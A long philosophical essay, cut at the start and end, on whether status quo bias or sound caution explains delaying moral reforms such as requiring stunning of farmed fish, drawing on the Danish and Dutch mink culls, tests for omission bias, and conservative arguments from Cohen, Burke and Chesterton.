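The last point doesn't depend on AI. If the pace of moral change has adapted to anything, it has adapted to the interests of those who can complain, and in the fish case waiting harms animals that can't. The answer is more convincing for a reform such as a new speed limit, where the people the change would burden are largely the people it would protect.

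Part of the answer still holds, because some steps in a review go no faster than they did thirty years ago. Physiologists have to raise the fish before they can study them, farm workers need practice with the equipment, and members of parliament can attend only so many meetings. Citizens may also need time to work out what they think, and it isn't clear that AI shortens that. A defender of a long review can shift the burden of proof back by identifying such steps and estimating how long each one takes, which amounts to drawing up the schedule again.

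### More arguments than people can check

AI could also be a reason to change the pace of moral reform, but people disagree about whether it should be faster or slower. Optimists expect AI to speed up the checking of moral arguments, while pessimists expect it to produce arguments faster than they can be checked.

Suppose a national ethics committee can examine ten moral arguments a year with care. If AI systems send it a hundred a year, the backlog grows by ninety a year. After five years, 450 arguments are waiting, and one that joins the end of the queue will wait 45 years. The committee can then spend less time on each argument, get more help, including from AI systems, or decline to examine most of them.

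If checking speeds up as much as writing, the committee keeps pace and each argument takes less time. If writing speeds up more, the committee has to filter the arguments it receives. Both are possible. The Pensatura prototype already tests arguments against objections, while the large number of AI-written papers sent to philosophy journals suggests that referees are already struggling. Neither outcome favours keeping the old arrangement, because reviewing slowly while accepting every argument for review stops working in both.

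A person who wants society to filter moral arguments more strictly easily passes the reversal test. They want a change toward more caution, so they don't have to explain why the present arrangement is ideal.

But stricter filtering doesn't justify a long review of the fish argument. Filtering is for choosing which arguments deserve careful study, and experts have already studied this one without refuting it. Someone who wants stricter filtering can object that the experts were too hasty and ask for a better study. If they accept that the study was thorough, the number of other arguments is no reason to delay this one. It may even be a reason to finish with it quickly, because the committee has others to read.

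### Why zero is special

Someone who wants stunning to begin immediately wants a review period of zero. The reversal test can't show that this person has status quo bias, because it would require considering a shorter review period, and none can be shorter than zero.

Zero can be the best value without being the usual kind of local optimum, because it is at the end of the range. A value in the middle has to be better than the values on both sides of it, while zero only has to be better than those on one side. The best value is often at an end of the range. For example, the best amount of lead in drinking water is none, and this isn't a coincidence that needs explaining.

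This helps people who want to act at once, but not those who defend a review of several years, since the usual length isn't near either end of the range. It also doesn't show that having no review is best. If the first month of checking would often uncover a serious mistake, a month would be better than nothing. That depends on what a month of checking is worth compared with a month of the harm, and the reversal test can't measure either.

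Someone at the other extreme, who never wants the law to change, also passes the test easily, because they would welcome ever longer reviews. The test puts pressure only on people in between, which is a weakness, since they may well be the most reasonable ones in the dispute. Hofmann pointed out the same weakness for enthusiasts of new technology, but here the most stubborn opponents of change escape the pressure too.

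People in the middle may also give a reply that depends on trust, which is that a shorter review would backfire because clever advocates would learn to push bad reforms through before anyone noticed the flaws. If their opponents think this unlikely and nothing can settle the disagreement, the test runs into the limit that follows from Clarke's criticism. The reply is stronger with examples of short reviews that went wrong in this way.

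Others may say that they don't know how long a review should last but want society to fix the length in advance, so that nobody can shorten the reviews of reforms they like and lengthen the rest. This is a good reason to have a rule, but it supports a two-year review as much as a six-year one, so it can't explain a preference for the familiar length.

### Stunning that arrives by accident

In the double reversal test, people consider what they would do if the change had already happened for some other reason. Suppose a bacterium spreads through fish farms when workers cut fish that are awake and thrashing. Inspectors order every farm to stun its fish before cutting them until a vaccine is ready. Two years later the vaccine arrives and the order is about to expire, but the review of the moral argument will take another four years. Should farms go back to killing fish that are awake?

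This use of the test needs only two states and two starting points, so it works for yes-or-no reforms, where the simple test fails. Many people who opposed a stunning law before the bacterium would probably feel uneasy about going back. If they would keep stunning now, they seem to have had a reason to want it before.

The equipment complicates this, because farms already have it after the accident. If the machines cost a farm 50 units over their lifetime, and stunning brings benefits worth 30 after running costs, someone can consistently oppose the law before the bacterium and oppose going back after it. We can remove this complication by asking whether farms should replace the machines when they wear out. Someone who says yes thinks stunning is worth its full price, so they had no obvious reason to resist it at the start, unless they have learned something since.

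People who want a review can agree to keep stunning until the review ends, on the principle that society should in the meantime keep whichever practice would do less harm if it continued. This principle gives different answers before and after the accident for a reason unrelated to habit.

Others would insist on going back to killing without stunning until the argument has passed its review. Strictly, this isn't status quo bias, since that is no longer the existing practice. They treat it as the normal practice even when no farm does it, and they need a different reason for doing so, perhaps that the state should never restrict farmers without a settled justification.

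### What Denmark did with its mink

Something like this happened on a national scale in Denmark, which in 2020 was the world's largest producer of mink fur. That November it killed all its farmed mink because officials feared that a mutated coronavirus from the animals would make vaccines less effective. The European Correspondent's *The (sad) return of the minks* (2025) puts the number of animals at 15 million; Reuters put it at about 17 million. The country then went without mink farming for two years under a temporary ban that ran to the end of 2022, though the ban wasn't imposed for the sake of the mink.

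In September 2022 the government let the ban expire, so farmers could breed mink again from January 2023. Health authorities had concluded that a much smaller industry with precautions against infection would pose only a limited risk. The agriculture minister, Rasmus Prehn, said that for the government the question had "only been about public health" (Reuters, in Inquirer's *Denmark to allow mink breeding again from 2023*).

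What happened to mink farming in Denmark is close to the situation in the double reversal test. An outside event stopped the practice, and the government allowed it again after judging that the cause had mostly passed. Someone who thought mink farming was acceptable in both 2019 and 2023 has been consistent, so the test shows no sign of status quo bias in that person.

We can infer less about the government from the result, because Prehn's remark suggests that it declined to ask the moral question at all. Letting the temporary ban expire was also the easy choice, since farming would become legal again unless somebody acted to stop it. The government may have let the ban expire because it cared about the mink industry or merely because it preferred to do nothing, and we cannot tell which from its decision.

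The Danish Animal Ethics Council (Det Dyreetiske Råd) called the shutdown a good occasion to consider what mink production should look like if it came back. It discussed whether the purpose of the production was acceptable, whether the production as it existed until 2020 was acceptable, and if not, on what welfare terms it should resume. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test leads to the same questions, though the council did not need the test to think of them.

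Members of the public were asking similar questions. In November 2020, a researcher who studied mink behaviour wrote to the council that there was great popular interest in the welfare of farmed mink, in an email published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament. The researcher had not expected this, since the shutdown was for public health reasons. An interruption can make people examine a practice for the first time. If that happened here, some of the earlier acceptance came from inattention rather than a preference for the status quo, and inattention may be easier to cure.

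Hardly any of Denmark's mink farmers chose to resume farming. Respect for Animals' *Only 1% of Denmark's Fur Farmers Want To Restart Mink Farming* cites Danish veterinary authority figures showing that 13 breeders applied for the compensation that would let them resume, while 1,246 applied for the compensation to close. Respect for Animals campaigns against fur and presents this as farmers rejecting the trade.

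It probably shows very little about their moral views. The industry was already struggling, the breeding animals were dead, and the state was offering money to those who closed. Malay Mail (2023) carried an interview with Poul Erik Vestergaard, a 62-year-old farmer who was turning his farm into a microbrewery. Without the cull, most of these people would presumably have kept breeding mink, at least for a while. Their behaviour depended heavily on where they started, but a farmer who has lost all his animals has good reasons to act differently from one who still has them.

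A second outside event came in June 2025, when the European Union put the mink on its list of invasive species. The listing bans keeping mink from 7 August 2027, with a transition period to August 2029. The Danish coalition then in office decided to apply for an exemption, but its successor dropped the application in October 2026. Ministeriet for Natur og Dyrevelfærd's *Danmark søger ikke om en særordning for mink* (2026) quotes the responsible minister, Christian Rabjerg Madsen, as saying that a trade should not continue merely because it has existed for a long time. He added that the government had chosen animal welfare.

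That sounds like an admission that earlier governments had been biased. The Social Democrats and the Moderates were in both the coalition that wanted the exemption and the one that gave it up. Another party in the new government said it had fought mink farming for decades, so the main argument against the cages was not new. But in July 2025 the European Food Safety Authority recommended better conditions, which Danish farms could have met only with major changes.

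The economic cost of a ban had changed far more than the arguments. About a thousand farms had kept mink before the cull, and in August 2026 there were seven. The Social Democrats' spokesperson cited the industry's small economic importance as one reason for not applying. A government may think a ban unjustified when it affects a thousand farms and justified when it affects seven, without bias in either judgment. Whether keeping a thousand farms open justified the suffering of millions of mink is a moral question, and Denmark avoided answering it until few farms were left.

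Both Danish decisions also ended in the default outcome. In 2022 mink farming would return unless the government acted, and it returned. In 2026 the farms would close unless the government acted, and the government did nothing. We would expect this from a government that favours whatever happens by default, but also from one that cares about welfare and costs, so two decisions are too few to tell which explanation is right. The plan for an exemption is some evidence against a preference for the default, since it would have required Denmark to act.

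Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of accidents, with a society deciding after each one whether to keep the change. They assume that each step is much like the last. In Denmark, the first accident destroyed most of the industry, which made the second decision far easier. This makes it risky to read a real case as an experiment, because accidents also change how hard it is to go back.

### What the Dutch did with theirs

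The Netherlands had already decided that mink farming was wrong, and its ban was to take full effect in January 2024. From April 2020 the coronavirus spread through Dutch farms as well. By the autumn the authorities had killed the animals on more than 65 farms, which held over half of the country's mink. The government announced on 28 August that it would end the industry early. Parliament passed the law in December, and according to Staatscourant (2021) the early ban applied from 8 January 2021. The original ban had taken thirteen and a half years to produce, while bringing its final date forward by almost three years took a little over four months.

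This looks like the better case for studying speed, because the only open question was when mink farming would end. Before the virus, Dutch politicians accepted three more years of it. Afterwards, the government wrote in its memorandum that people felt restocking the farms for two or three years would be pointless and unethical, and saw the killing as a natural moment to stop. Why did three more years seem acceptable in 2019 but unethical in 2020?

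People may have been tolerating those years only because they were already scheduled, which would be status quo bias or something very like it. But the virus is another possible explanation. The government put public health first among its reasons and warned that new animals might catch the virus and have to be killed again. The virus was still circulating in January 2021. The double reversal test is about what people would do once the cause of the accident has gone, and the Dutch never had to decide that. Denmark did, but it had no ban in law, so neither country provides a complete test.

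The Dutch had also given a reason for the long transition. When mink farmers sued the state over the ban, the appeal court upheld it in 2015, largely because farmers could have seen it coming and had eleven years to adjust. In 2020 the government accepted that farmers had been entitled to expect it not to shorten this period on ethical grounds alone. Keeping to the schedule therefore partly meant keeping a promise to people who had relied on it, which is not simply attachment to the status quo. It is less clear why the promise had to be for eleven years. The court's finding that eleven were enough doesn't mean that eight would have been too few.

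The government could break the promise because it compensated the farmers. Researchers at Wageningen estimated that closing early would cost the farmers between €90 million and €120 million. The state reserved €150 million for compensation and, according to NL Times' *Compensation for mink farmers much more expensive than anticipated* (2021), expected to need another €12.6 million. The farmers' organisations wanted full damages and objected strongly to using ethical arguments to justify closing the farms early.

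For fish, the sum would pay for equipment rather than for closing an industry, and it could be paid before the review. If the state bought the machines, farms would have much less reason to ask for time to adjust. Some people might still want years of delay, but it would be easier to tell whether they wanted the time to check the argument.

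## Which other tests separate bias from caution?

Someone who wants a long review can pass the reversal test by drawing up a schedule, and the test doesn't challenge people at the extremes. Four other tests for bias need only two options, so they work for a yes-or-no law as well as for a number of years.

### Hiding which practice exists

A government could put a neutral question, like Samuelson and Zeckhauser's about the cash inheritance, to citizens who have not followed the fish debate. The question would describe two ways of killing farmed fish. In method A, a machine makes the fish unconscious within a second or so, but it costs a few cents extra per fish and occasionally fails. In method B, the fish die over several minutes, and scientists disagree about how much they feel. Without being told which method farms use now, the citizens would choose which one farms should use for the next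 four years while physiologists investigate.

Most people would probably choose A, since a few cents is a small price for reducing the risk of a lot of pain. If they then learn that farms use B and prefer to wait, they have to explain why learning this changed their choice.

They may have a good answer. Nebel lists three considerations that often favour keeping what exists: the cost of switching, uncertainty about what the alternative is like, and the effort of thinking everything through again. To illustrate the last, he says he always cycles to a place by the same route because working out the best one each time would be too much trouble. In the fish case, farms already own knives and ice but not stunning machines, and their workers know what tends to go wrong with B.

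The test's main flaw is that it hides these facts along with the status quo. Nebel compares this to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents. Rawls hid people's talents because he thought them morally irrelevant. A test that hides the status quo treats it as irrelevant too, so we should expect a preference for it to disappear. We could add the cost of installing the machines to the description, but then most readers would guess which method farms use.

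Neutral wording is also hard to find. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that a safe programme would save 200 people, and 72% chose it over a gamble. The other group read that it would let 400 people die, which is the same result, and only 22% chose it. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found that positive or negative wording shifts moral judgments by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. After a correction for publication bias (journals' preference for striking results), the shift was 0.22 standard deviations. "Loses consciousness within a second" and "receives an electric shock" can describe the same fish, so each side should get to edit the text before anyone reads it.

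### Signing the order to wait

People usually have to act to change a practice but not to keep it. A preference for waiting may therefore come from omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from inaction as less bad than equal harm from action.

Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, summarise an experiment they published in 1990. They asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. If all that matters is whether the child survives, the answer should be just under 10. Most people answered well below 9. Their average answer was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

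An average of 5 means these people gave a death from the vaccine about twice the weight of a death from the flu. They may have done so partly because they put the two kinds of death in separate mental accounts. They were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they read that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway.

In a later experiment, Ritov and Baron told people that keeping the status quo required action and giving it up did not, and people favoured giving it up. When both options required action, people showed no preference for the status quo. Much of what looks like attachment to an existing practice may therefore be reluctance to act. But in their 1994 experiments, Baron and Ritov also found some attachment to the status quo that omission bias did not explain.

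The evidence for omission bias has weaknesses. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb challenge the standard interpretation of the vaccine studies. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 49 results from 13 articles and found a moderate average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77 and some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Voters may therefore be more willing to forgive a government for waiting than to choose waiting themselves, and ministers who expect this have a reason to delay that is unrelated to the fish.

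We can test for omission bias by removing the option of doing nothing. Suppose the minister has to sign one of two orders. The first permits farms to kill fish without stunning for four more years, and the second requires stunning until the review ends. A minister who would willingly do nothing for four years but would hesitate to sign the first order has been relying on the difference between acting and not acting.

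Suppose the expected harm of four more years without stunning is 10 units, and the expected harm of an order to stun is 7. A minister who doubles the weight of harm from acting, as the reluctant people in the vaccine experiment did, counts the 7 as 14 and waits. A minister who weighs both harms equally requires stunning. Omission bias of this size changes the decision only when the order's expected harm is between 5 and 10 units, because both ministers would require stunning below that range and neither would above it.

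The test's main flaw is that it assumes the difference between acting and not acting is morally irrelevant. Baron and Ritov call the tendency to favor inaction a bias because it stops people from achieving the outcomes they want. But many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and on that view a parent who refuses the vaccine may not have made a mistake. *Nudging Immunity*, which argues for vaccinating children in schools by default, accepts that the tendency is not necessarily irrational and that people might still have it after careful reflection.

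Even if doing harm is worse than allowing it, this may not favour waiting in the fish case. In the vaccine story, a virus kills the child and the parent fails to prevent it. But workers cut farmed fish open during a review, so a farmer who continues the practice while waiting for the results is doing the harm, if it is a harm. The state is involved too, since it licenses the farms and buys their fish for hospital kitchens.

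In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule argue that the distinction between acts and omissions is misleading when applied to a government, because a government is a special kind of moral agent. Critics replied that a state that fails to deter a murder has not done what the murderer did. Similarly, a state that permits unstunned killing does less to the fish than the farm does, while a state that forces a farmer to buy a machine is clearly doing something to the farmer. The distinction therefore gives some support to a legislator who wants to wait, but very little to a farmer or a hospital's buyer.

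### Trading places

People who ask for a review rarely bear the harm that continues during it, so we can ask whether they would still accept the wait if they did. For example, hardly anyone would agree to suffocate on ice, as some fish do, while a committee finished its review.

But we have to ask the same question of the people a mistaken reform would harm. Suppose a family closes its carp farm because it can't afford the machine, and two years later physiologists find a flaw in the argument. The family would not have agreed to give up its livelihood so that the country could act quickly. Each side would reject the policy that harms it, so the test's result depends on which side we ask.

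The test works better when one person faces both risks. In the flu story, each of the 10,000 children has 10 chances in 10,000 of dying without the vaccine and, say, 6 with it. A parent who refuses the vaccine at that level of risk can see, by trading places with the child, that refusing makes the child more likely to die.

We could treat the fish in the same way by imagining that we don't know whom we will turn out to be. Say a farm employs ten people and kills 400,000 fish during a four-year review. If we are equally likely to be any of them, we will almost certainly be a fish, and we would want stunning to start at once. A fish may count for much less than a person, but even if it counts for a thousandth as much, the fish together count as much as 400 people. We also have to compare a few minutes of pain with the loss of a job. The answer depends on how we weigh these, and we can't get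 those weights from the test.

The main flaw of the trading-places test in this case is that it assumes fish have experiences. When we imagine dying as a fish, we put a human mind into the fish's body, along with our dread of suffocation. Physiologists are trying to find out whether fish feel anything like this. We can roughly correct for the flaw by imagining some chance that, as a fish, we would feel nothing. The size of that chance should depend on the evidence about fish, not on how vividly we imagine the scene.

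The test can still expose a double standard. For example, a legislator may think four years is a reasonable wait for the fish but would demand action within weeks if a practice might be causing dogs the same amount of pain. The legislator then has to point to a difference between the animals that justifies the longer wait for the fish.

### Would the same wait have been right in the past?

Another test is to ask whether the proposed review would have been right for reforms whose results we already know. Someone who wants six years of review after experts have failed to refute an argument can ask whether the abolition of slavery or the desegregation of schools should have waited that long. Most people would be ashamed to say yes. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives a milder example of misplaced resistance in coffee, which people once considered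 an unacceptable drug and some countries banned. Judged by these cases, a six-year wait for the fish looks too long.

But people choose these examples because the reforms proved right. In an article on interest.co.nz, Agar and Whatley describe a similar habit with technology, where we remember the moon landing and forget the inventions that never delivered what people promised. Suppose learned people urged twenty reforms over a century, twelve of them right and eight wrong. Someone who remembers ten of the right ones and two of the wrong ones will think 83% were right, when the true figure is 60%. Reforms that a review stopped are especially easy to forget, because they never took effect.

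*Biases in bioethics* (Hofmann, 2023) describes two further problems. Hindsight bias makes past events seem more predictable than they were, and outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of how good it was when it was made. We therefore have to ask what people could have known at the time, and the list has to include a reform that went wrong.

Eugenic sterilisation in the United States is a clear case. In the early twentieth century, many American scientists, doctors and social reformers argued that the state should stop people with supposedly hereditary defects from having children. They saw this as a humane reform that would spare future generations much suffering. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and Virginia passed one in 1924. Officials at a Virginia institution then chose Carrie Buck, a young woman they had classed as feeble-minded,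 for a court case to test the new law.

In Buck v. Bell (1927) the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's compulsory sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered sterilisation. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, most of them after the ruling.

The argument had a flaw that people could have found at the time. Suppose a trait is recessive, which means that a person shows it only after inheriting the gene for it from both parents. If 1 person in 100 shows the trait, about 10% of the copies of that gene in the population are the version that causes it. Call this share *q*. If the state prevents everyone who shows the trait from having children, then

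- share after *n* generations = *q* / (1 + *nq*)

To reduce the trait from 1 person in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the gene's share has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.032. This takes about 22 generations, or more than five hundred years, because most copies of the gene are in people who don't show the trait. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, ten years before the ruling. So the promised benefit would have been tiny even if the reformers had been right that the defects were hereditary, and they were often wrong about that.

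This case supports careful checking but not any particular length of review. Twenty years passed between Indiana's law and the ruling, and a flaw in the argument had been pointed out in print for half that time. The historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck's own lawyer, a former member of the institution's board, called no witnesses for her. Her side got no real hearing, and more years of the same process would probably not have helped.

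The test's main flaw is therefore the choice of cases, and adding one failure doesn't remove it. Advocates of stunning will say that their reform resembles abolition, because it requires the strong to give something up for the weak, whereas sterilisation harmed the weak. Their opponents can point out that educated people also thought the case for sterilisation was humane and scientific. Both comparisons are fair, and the test can't settle which matters more. A reviewer can still use it to ask whether anyone has already published a serious objection that the experts passed over.

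### The opposite bias

Advocates of fast reform can have their own bias, which Hofmann calls progress bias. In *Internal barriers to efficiency* (2021), he sums up the attitude as "New is better than old".

Hofmann is writing about health care, where three sets of recommendations together identify 1,350 low-value technologies still in use. Enthusiasm for new treatments may not drive out the old ones because, Hofmann argues, people tend to think of medical progress as adding things, not removing them. Status quo bias and enthusiasm for new things can then work together to keep a poor treatment in place. Similarly, a government might buy machines for stunning fish because new equipment looks like progress, and ignore the option of farming fewer fish, which could prevent more suffering.

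Status quo bias and novelty bias can also exist side by side in one profession. *Cognitive biases as interrupters in evidence based practice decision-making* asked leaders among medical librarians which biases they saw most often in their colleagues. Status quo bias and a reluctance to abandon past investments ranked highest, and novelty bias came third.

A test that detects only status quo bias can't show which side is more biased. Suppose 100 people want to wait and 100 want to act now, and 30 people in each group hold their view only because of a bias. If the test detects two-thirds of the people with status quo bias and nobody with progress bias, it will identify 20 people who want to wait and none who want to act. The result is a fair challenge to each of those 20, but it doesn't show that bias is mainly a problem among people who want to wait, and passing the test shouldn't count in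 favour of the reformers.

The neutral description is the fairest of the four tests because it hides which practice is old and which is new. Trading places is fair if we question both sides, and looking at past reforms is fair if we include the ones that failed. The test of signing the order to wait reveals only reluctance to act.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) use a design that can detect bias either for or against acting. They give AI models 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for instructions. The question is whether you will ask the friend to do it. In the mirrored version, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will stop him. Answering no both times leaves the deer in pain in one version and lets it die in the other, so the answers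 reflect a preference for not acting rather than a view about the deer. Answering yes both times shows a bias toward acting.

The fish-farming test needs a different argument in each version. In the first, farms kill fish without stunning them, and an AI has written an unrefuted argument for stunning. In the second, farms already stun fish, and an equally respected AI argument holds that stunning wastes money and raises food prices for the poor. Someone who would change the law at once in both cases may be too impressed by new arguments, while someone who would wait in both may be too attached to current practice. Neither pattern proves a bias, because either person may be following a good rule for handling arguments. Someone who favors stunning in both cases may care more about suffering than about prices.

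PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research in which AI models showed more omission bias than people, so their opinions on this may not be neutral. In tests by Lee and colleagues, eight models, mostly small or old ones, answered no to both versions 30% of the time on average. When the researchers told them to imagine the reversed situation before their final answer, the figure rose to 57%. Lee and colleagues suspect that this happened because the models had to give a tentative answer first and then found reasons for it. When the models instead began by stating a general moral principle, the figure fell to 21%, although they answered yes to both versions 11% of the time, up from 6%. If people behave the same way, they should write down their principle about moral reforms before they hear which practice exists.

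Asking one mirrored question isn't enough either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten models that varied the wording, option order and answer labels separately. One model looked almost unbiased when comparing its answers to a question and its mirror image, yet it had the strongest preference of the ten for affirmative verdicts. A person's answers about the fish could be biased in a similar way without showing it, so anyone who uses mirrored questions to accuse someone of bias should ask them in several forms.

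## What good reasons are there to keep the present practice for now?

Someone who does badly on all of these tests may still be right to wait, because good reasons can support a biased person's view. The most obvious reason is doubt about the argument for reform. But people also give reasons that would matter even if that argument were sound. They say that we should preserve some things because they already exist, that old customs reflect accumulated knowledge, that change is disruptive, or that people should understand a moral reason before they act on it.

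### Valuing what already exists

G. A. Cohen was a Marxist, which makes him an unlikely defender of conservatism. He taught at All Souls College, Oxford, and began to write on the subject when the college was considering outside money, as Michael Otsuka recalls in the *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of Cohen's work. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. An opponent of a moral reform could use his idea like this:

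1. A valuable thing deserves care as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it.
2. So we have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could replace it with something equally good or somewhat better.
3. The present practice is a valuable thing of this kind.
4. So we have a reason to keep it, even if the reform would be somewhat better.

The first two steps are hard to reject entirely. In the Bible, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, then gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as he had. Nebel thinks Job still has reason to regret the exchange, because killing someone's children and supplying others doesn't make things better. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) imagine that Michelangelo could destroy his David and use the same rare material for a more beautiful statue of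 Eve. On Cohen's view, he should keep the David. But Cohen accepts that a large enough improvement can justify a replacement, as long as we regret what we lose.

Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book, expresses this as a condition. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing gets. Then

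- replace the existing thing only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Suppose a village's way of farming carp is worth 100, and the fact that it already exists adds 10. The village should then turn down an alternative worth 105 and accept one worth 115. Cohen declined to say how large this extra weight should be, and Harry (2007) partly objected to that in *The Truth in Conservatism*, an otherwise admiring blog post.

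If the village had started with the system worth 105, it would have been right to keep that one, so what people should prefer can depend on where they start. Following the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, Nebel describes someone whose preferences change in this way as having one ranking for each starting point. The rankings don't contradict each other, because the person never holds two at once. This is a serious answer to the charge of bias, since someone could favour whichever of two practices already exists without making a mistake. But it works only if both practices are valuable and the difference between them is small.

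Nebel accepts that neither condition holds for a serious wrong. Keeping an unjust or harmful state of affairs preserves something bad, and the principle gives no reason to do that. He thinks that injustice and harm matter more, in most cases, than preserving existing things of value. He also warns that people may use the principle to rationalise a preference they already had. Nor does the principle give oppressed people a reason to keep a situation they have come to prefer. Nebel can criticise that preference without calling it status quo bias, because being dominated is a reason against preferring the situation, even for someone who is used to it.

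Many practices mix good and bad, so we have to ask which part the principle protects. In the Czech Republic, families traditionally eat carp at Christmas, and sellers set up tubs of live fish in the streets. Someone could reasonably cherish the meal, the market and the old carp ponds. A law requiring people to stun the carp with a blow to the head before cutting it would preserve all three. It would spare the fish a few minutes of dying, and hardly anybody values those minutes for their own sake.

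Even strong public attachment doesn't settle whether the principle applies. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its old recipe with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings, and customers were so angry that the company brought the original back. Nebel doubts that his principle covers this case, because a soft drink is valuable only as a means, unless we count it as part of a culture. A method of slaughter seems more like the drink than like the David, since it too is valued as a means.

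Bader raises a further difficulty about existing things that are bad. Suppose the bias works in reverse for them, so that an existing bad thing counts as worse because it exists. If a practice has a value of −10, with another −3 for existing, then replacing it with something worth −12 would look like an improvement, since −12 is better than −13. Once the new thing exists, it counts as −15, so we should replace it with something worth −14, and each step makes the world worse. The sensible response is to limit the bias to good things, in which case it can't support someone who defends a wrong. The reversed version wouldn't support them either, since it would add a reason to replace the practice.

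In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel narrows the principle. He now argues that we have reason to preserve a thing when it is worth caring about for its own sake and preservation is good for it. Survival might have been good for the Nazi Party, he says, but that gave nobody a reason to preserve it. Nebel leaves open exactly which things qualify, but sentient beings are among the likeliest candidates after people. If fish are sentient and qualify, we have reason to keep each one alive, and farming another equally happy fish does not make up for killing it. The principle may therefore count against killing fish at all, rather than support the present practice.

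Quigley (2024) explains the bias differently in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*. People become attached to what makes up their lives, losing it hurts, and it is good to be content with much of what one has instead of always looking for something better. This explains why a fish worker might dislike a new way of doing a familiar job. But contentment is more admirable when we ourselves put up with the defect, such as an old kitchen or a spouse's bad jokes, than when the defect hurts somebody else.

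### Reasons nobody can state

Edmund Burke, the Anglo-Irish politician who attacked the French Revolution, thought that people should distrust their own reasoning. Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), wrote that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that we do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". Conservatives still tend to trust experience over theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*. As an argument for keeping a practice, the idea goes like this:

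1. One person, or one generation, has seen only a little of what can go wrong.
2. A custom that has lasted has come through the trials of many generations, who dropped or altered what did not work.
3. So a lasting custom probably does something useful, even if nobody can say what it is.
4. So we should not give it up merely because we can't answer an argument against it.

Research on cultural evolution has found customs whose benefits are hard to see. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, so most of this work looks pointless. But people who skip it can poison themselves slowly over years, and would have trouble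 tracing the illness to the cooking. A visitor who persuaded them to use a shorter recipe could have done serious harm, even with a good argument.

The cassava custom lasted because the people who followed it were also the people who fell ill. That connection is missing when the harm falls on somebody else. Suppose a custom brings a benefit *b* to those who control it and a harm *c* to others, and let *w*, between 0 and 1, be how much influence the others have. Then

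- the custom tends to survive when *b* > *wc*

If harm to a custom's victims counts as much as the benefit to others in determining whether the custom survives, its survival is evidence that the benefit exceeds the harm. If the harm counts only a tenth as much, the custom can survive while doing nearly ten times as much harm as good. If the harm doesn't count at all, the custom survives however large the harm is, so its age is no evidence of how much its victims suffer. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, although enslaved people resisted it, because they had so little power.

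The political theorist Xavier Márquez gives a careful modern version of the argument. In his 2010 blog post *Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism IV.5*, he treats an institution's long survival in varied circumstances as evidence that it is resilient. *An Epistemic Argument for Conservatism* (Márquez, 2016) explains the reasoning. A basic institution lasts partly because the people it regulates accept it. They accept it partly because it avoids results they find intolerable, and what people find intolerable has some connection with what really is intolerable. The argument therefore depends on acceptance by those the institution regulates, which fish can't give or withhold. Márquez also restricts his claim to the institutions with the widest scope, such as property, and accepts that we may need to know much less before changing smaller ones, which surely include slaughter rules.

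Fish have had a little indirect influence on how farmers treat them. Stress before death makes the flesh of many fish stiffen sooner and soften, so farmers had a reason to reduce the stress that spoiled their product. Selection of this kind would remove only the suffering that damaged the flesh.

So the present way of killing fish probably does reflect knowledge, but the knowledge is about food. Ice keeps the flesh fresh, and cutting the gills drains blood that would otherwise discolour the flesh. A reformer who didn't know this could write a bad law. For instance, electric stunning with the wrong current can break a fish's spine and leave blood spots in the meat.

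The English writer G. K. Chesterton argued that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should have to find out why somebody put it there before removing it. Once he knows, we may let him take it down. People often cite Chesterton's fence alongside Burke, but the two differ on how long a reform should wait. Chesterton's reformer can finish his task by finding out what the ice and the gill cut are for and checking that stunning is compatible with both. Burke wanted thinkers to look for the hidden wisdom in a prejudice, and remarked with approval that "they seldom fail" to find it. A search that almost always succeeds would also succeed for a bad custom. And if people may assume a hidden reason even when they find none, no investigation can ever be long enough.

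Burke's point that each person's private stock of reason is small applies less well to an AI model's argument than to a lone philosopher's, since the model learned from what many people wrote over several centuries. But written records leave out much of what Burke had in mind. A fish worker's sense of when a fish is properly dead, for example, may not be in any book. Learning it would mean asking fish workers, which takes some months.

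### What changes with time and what doesn't

The cost of changing over is the most common practical reason for delay, and in its simplest form the argument is short:

1. Stopping a practice has costs that continuing it avoids.
2. These costs are smaller if the change comes later.
3. So we should change later.

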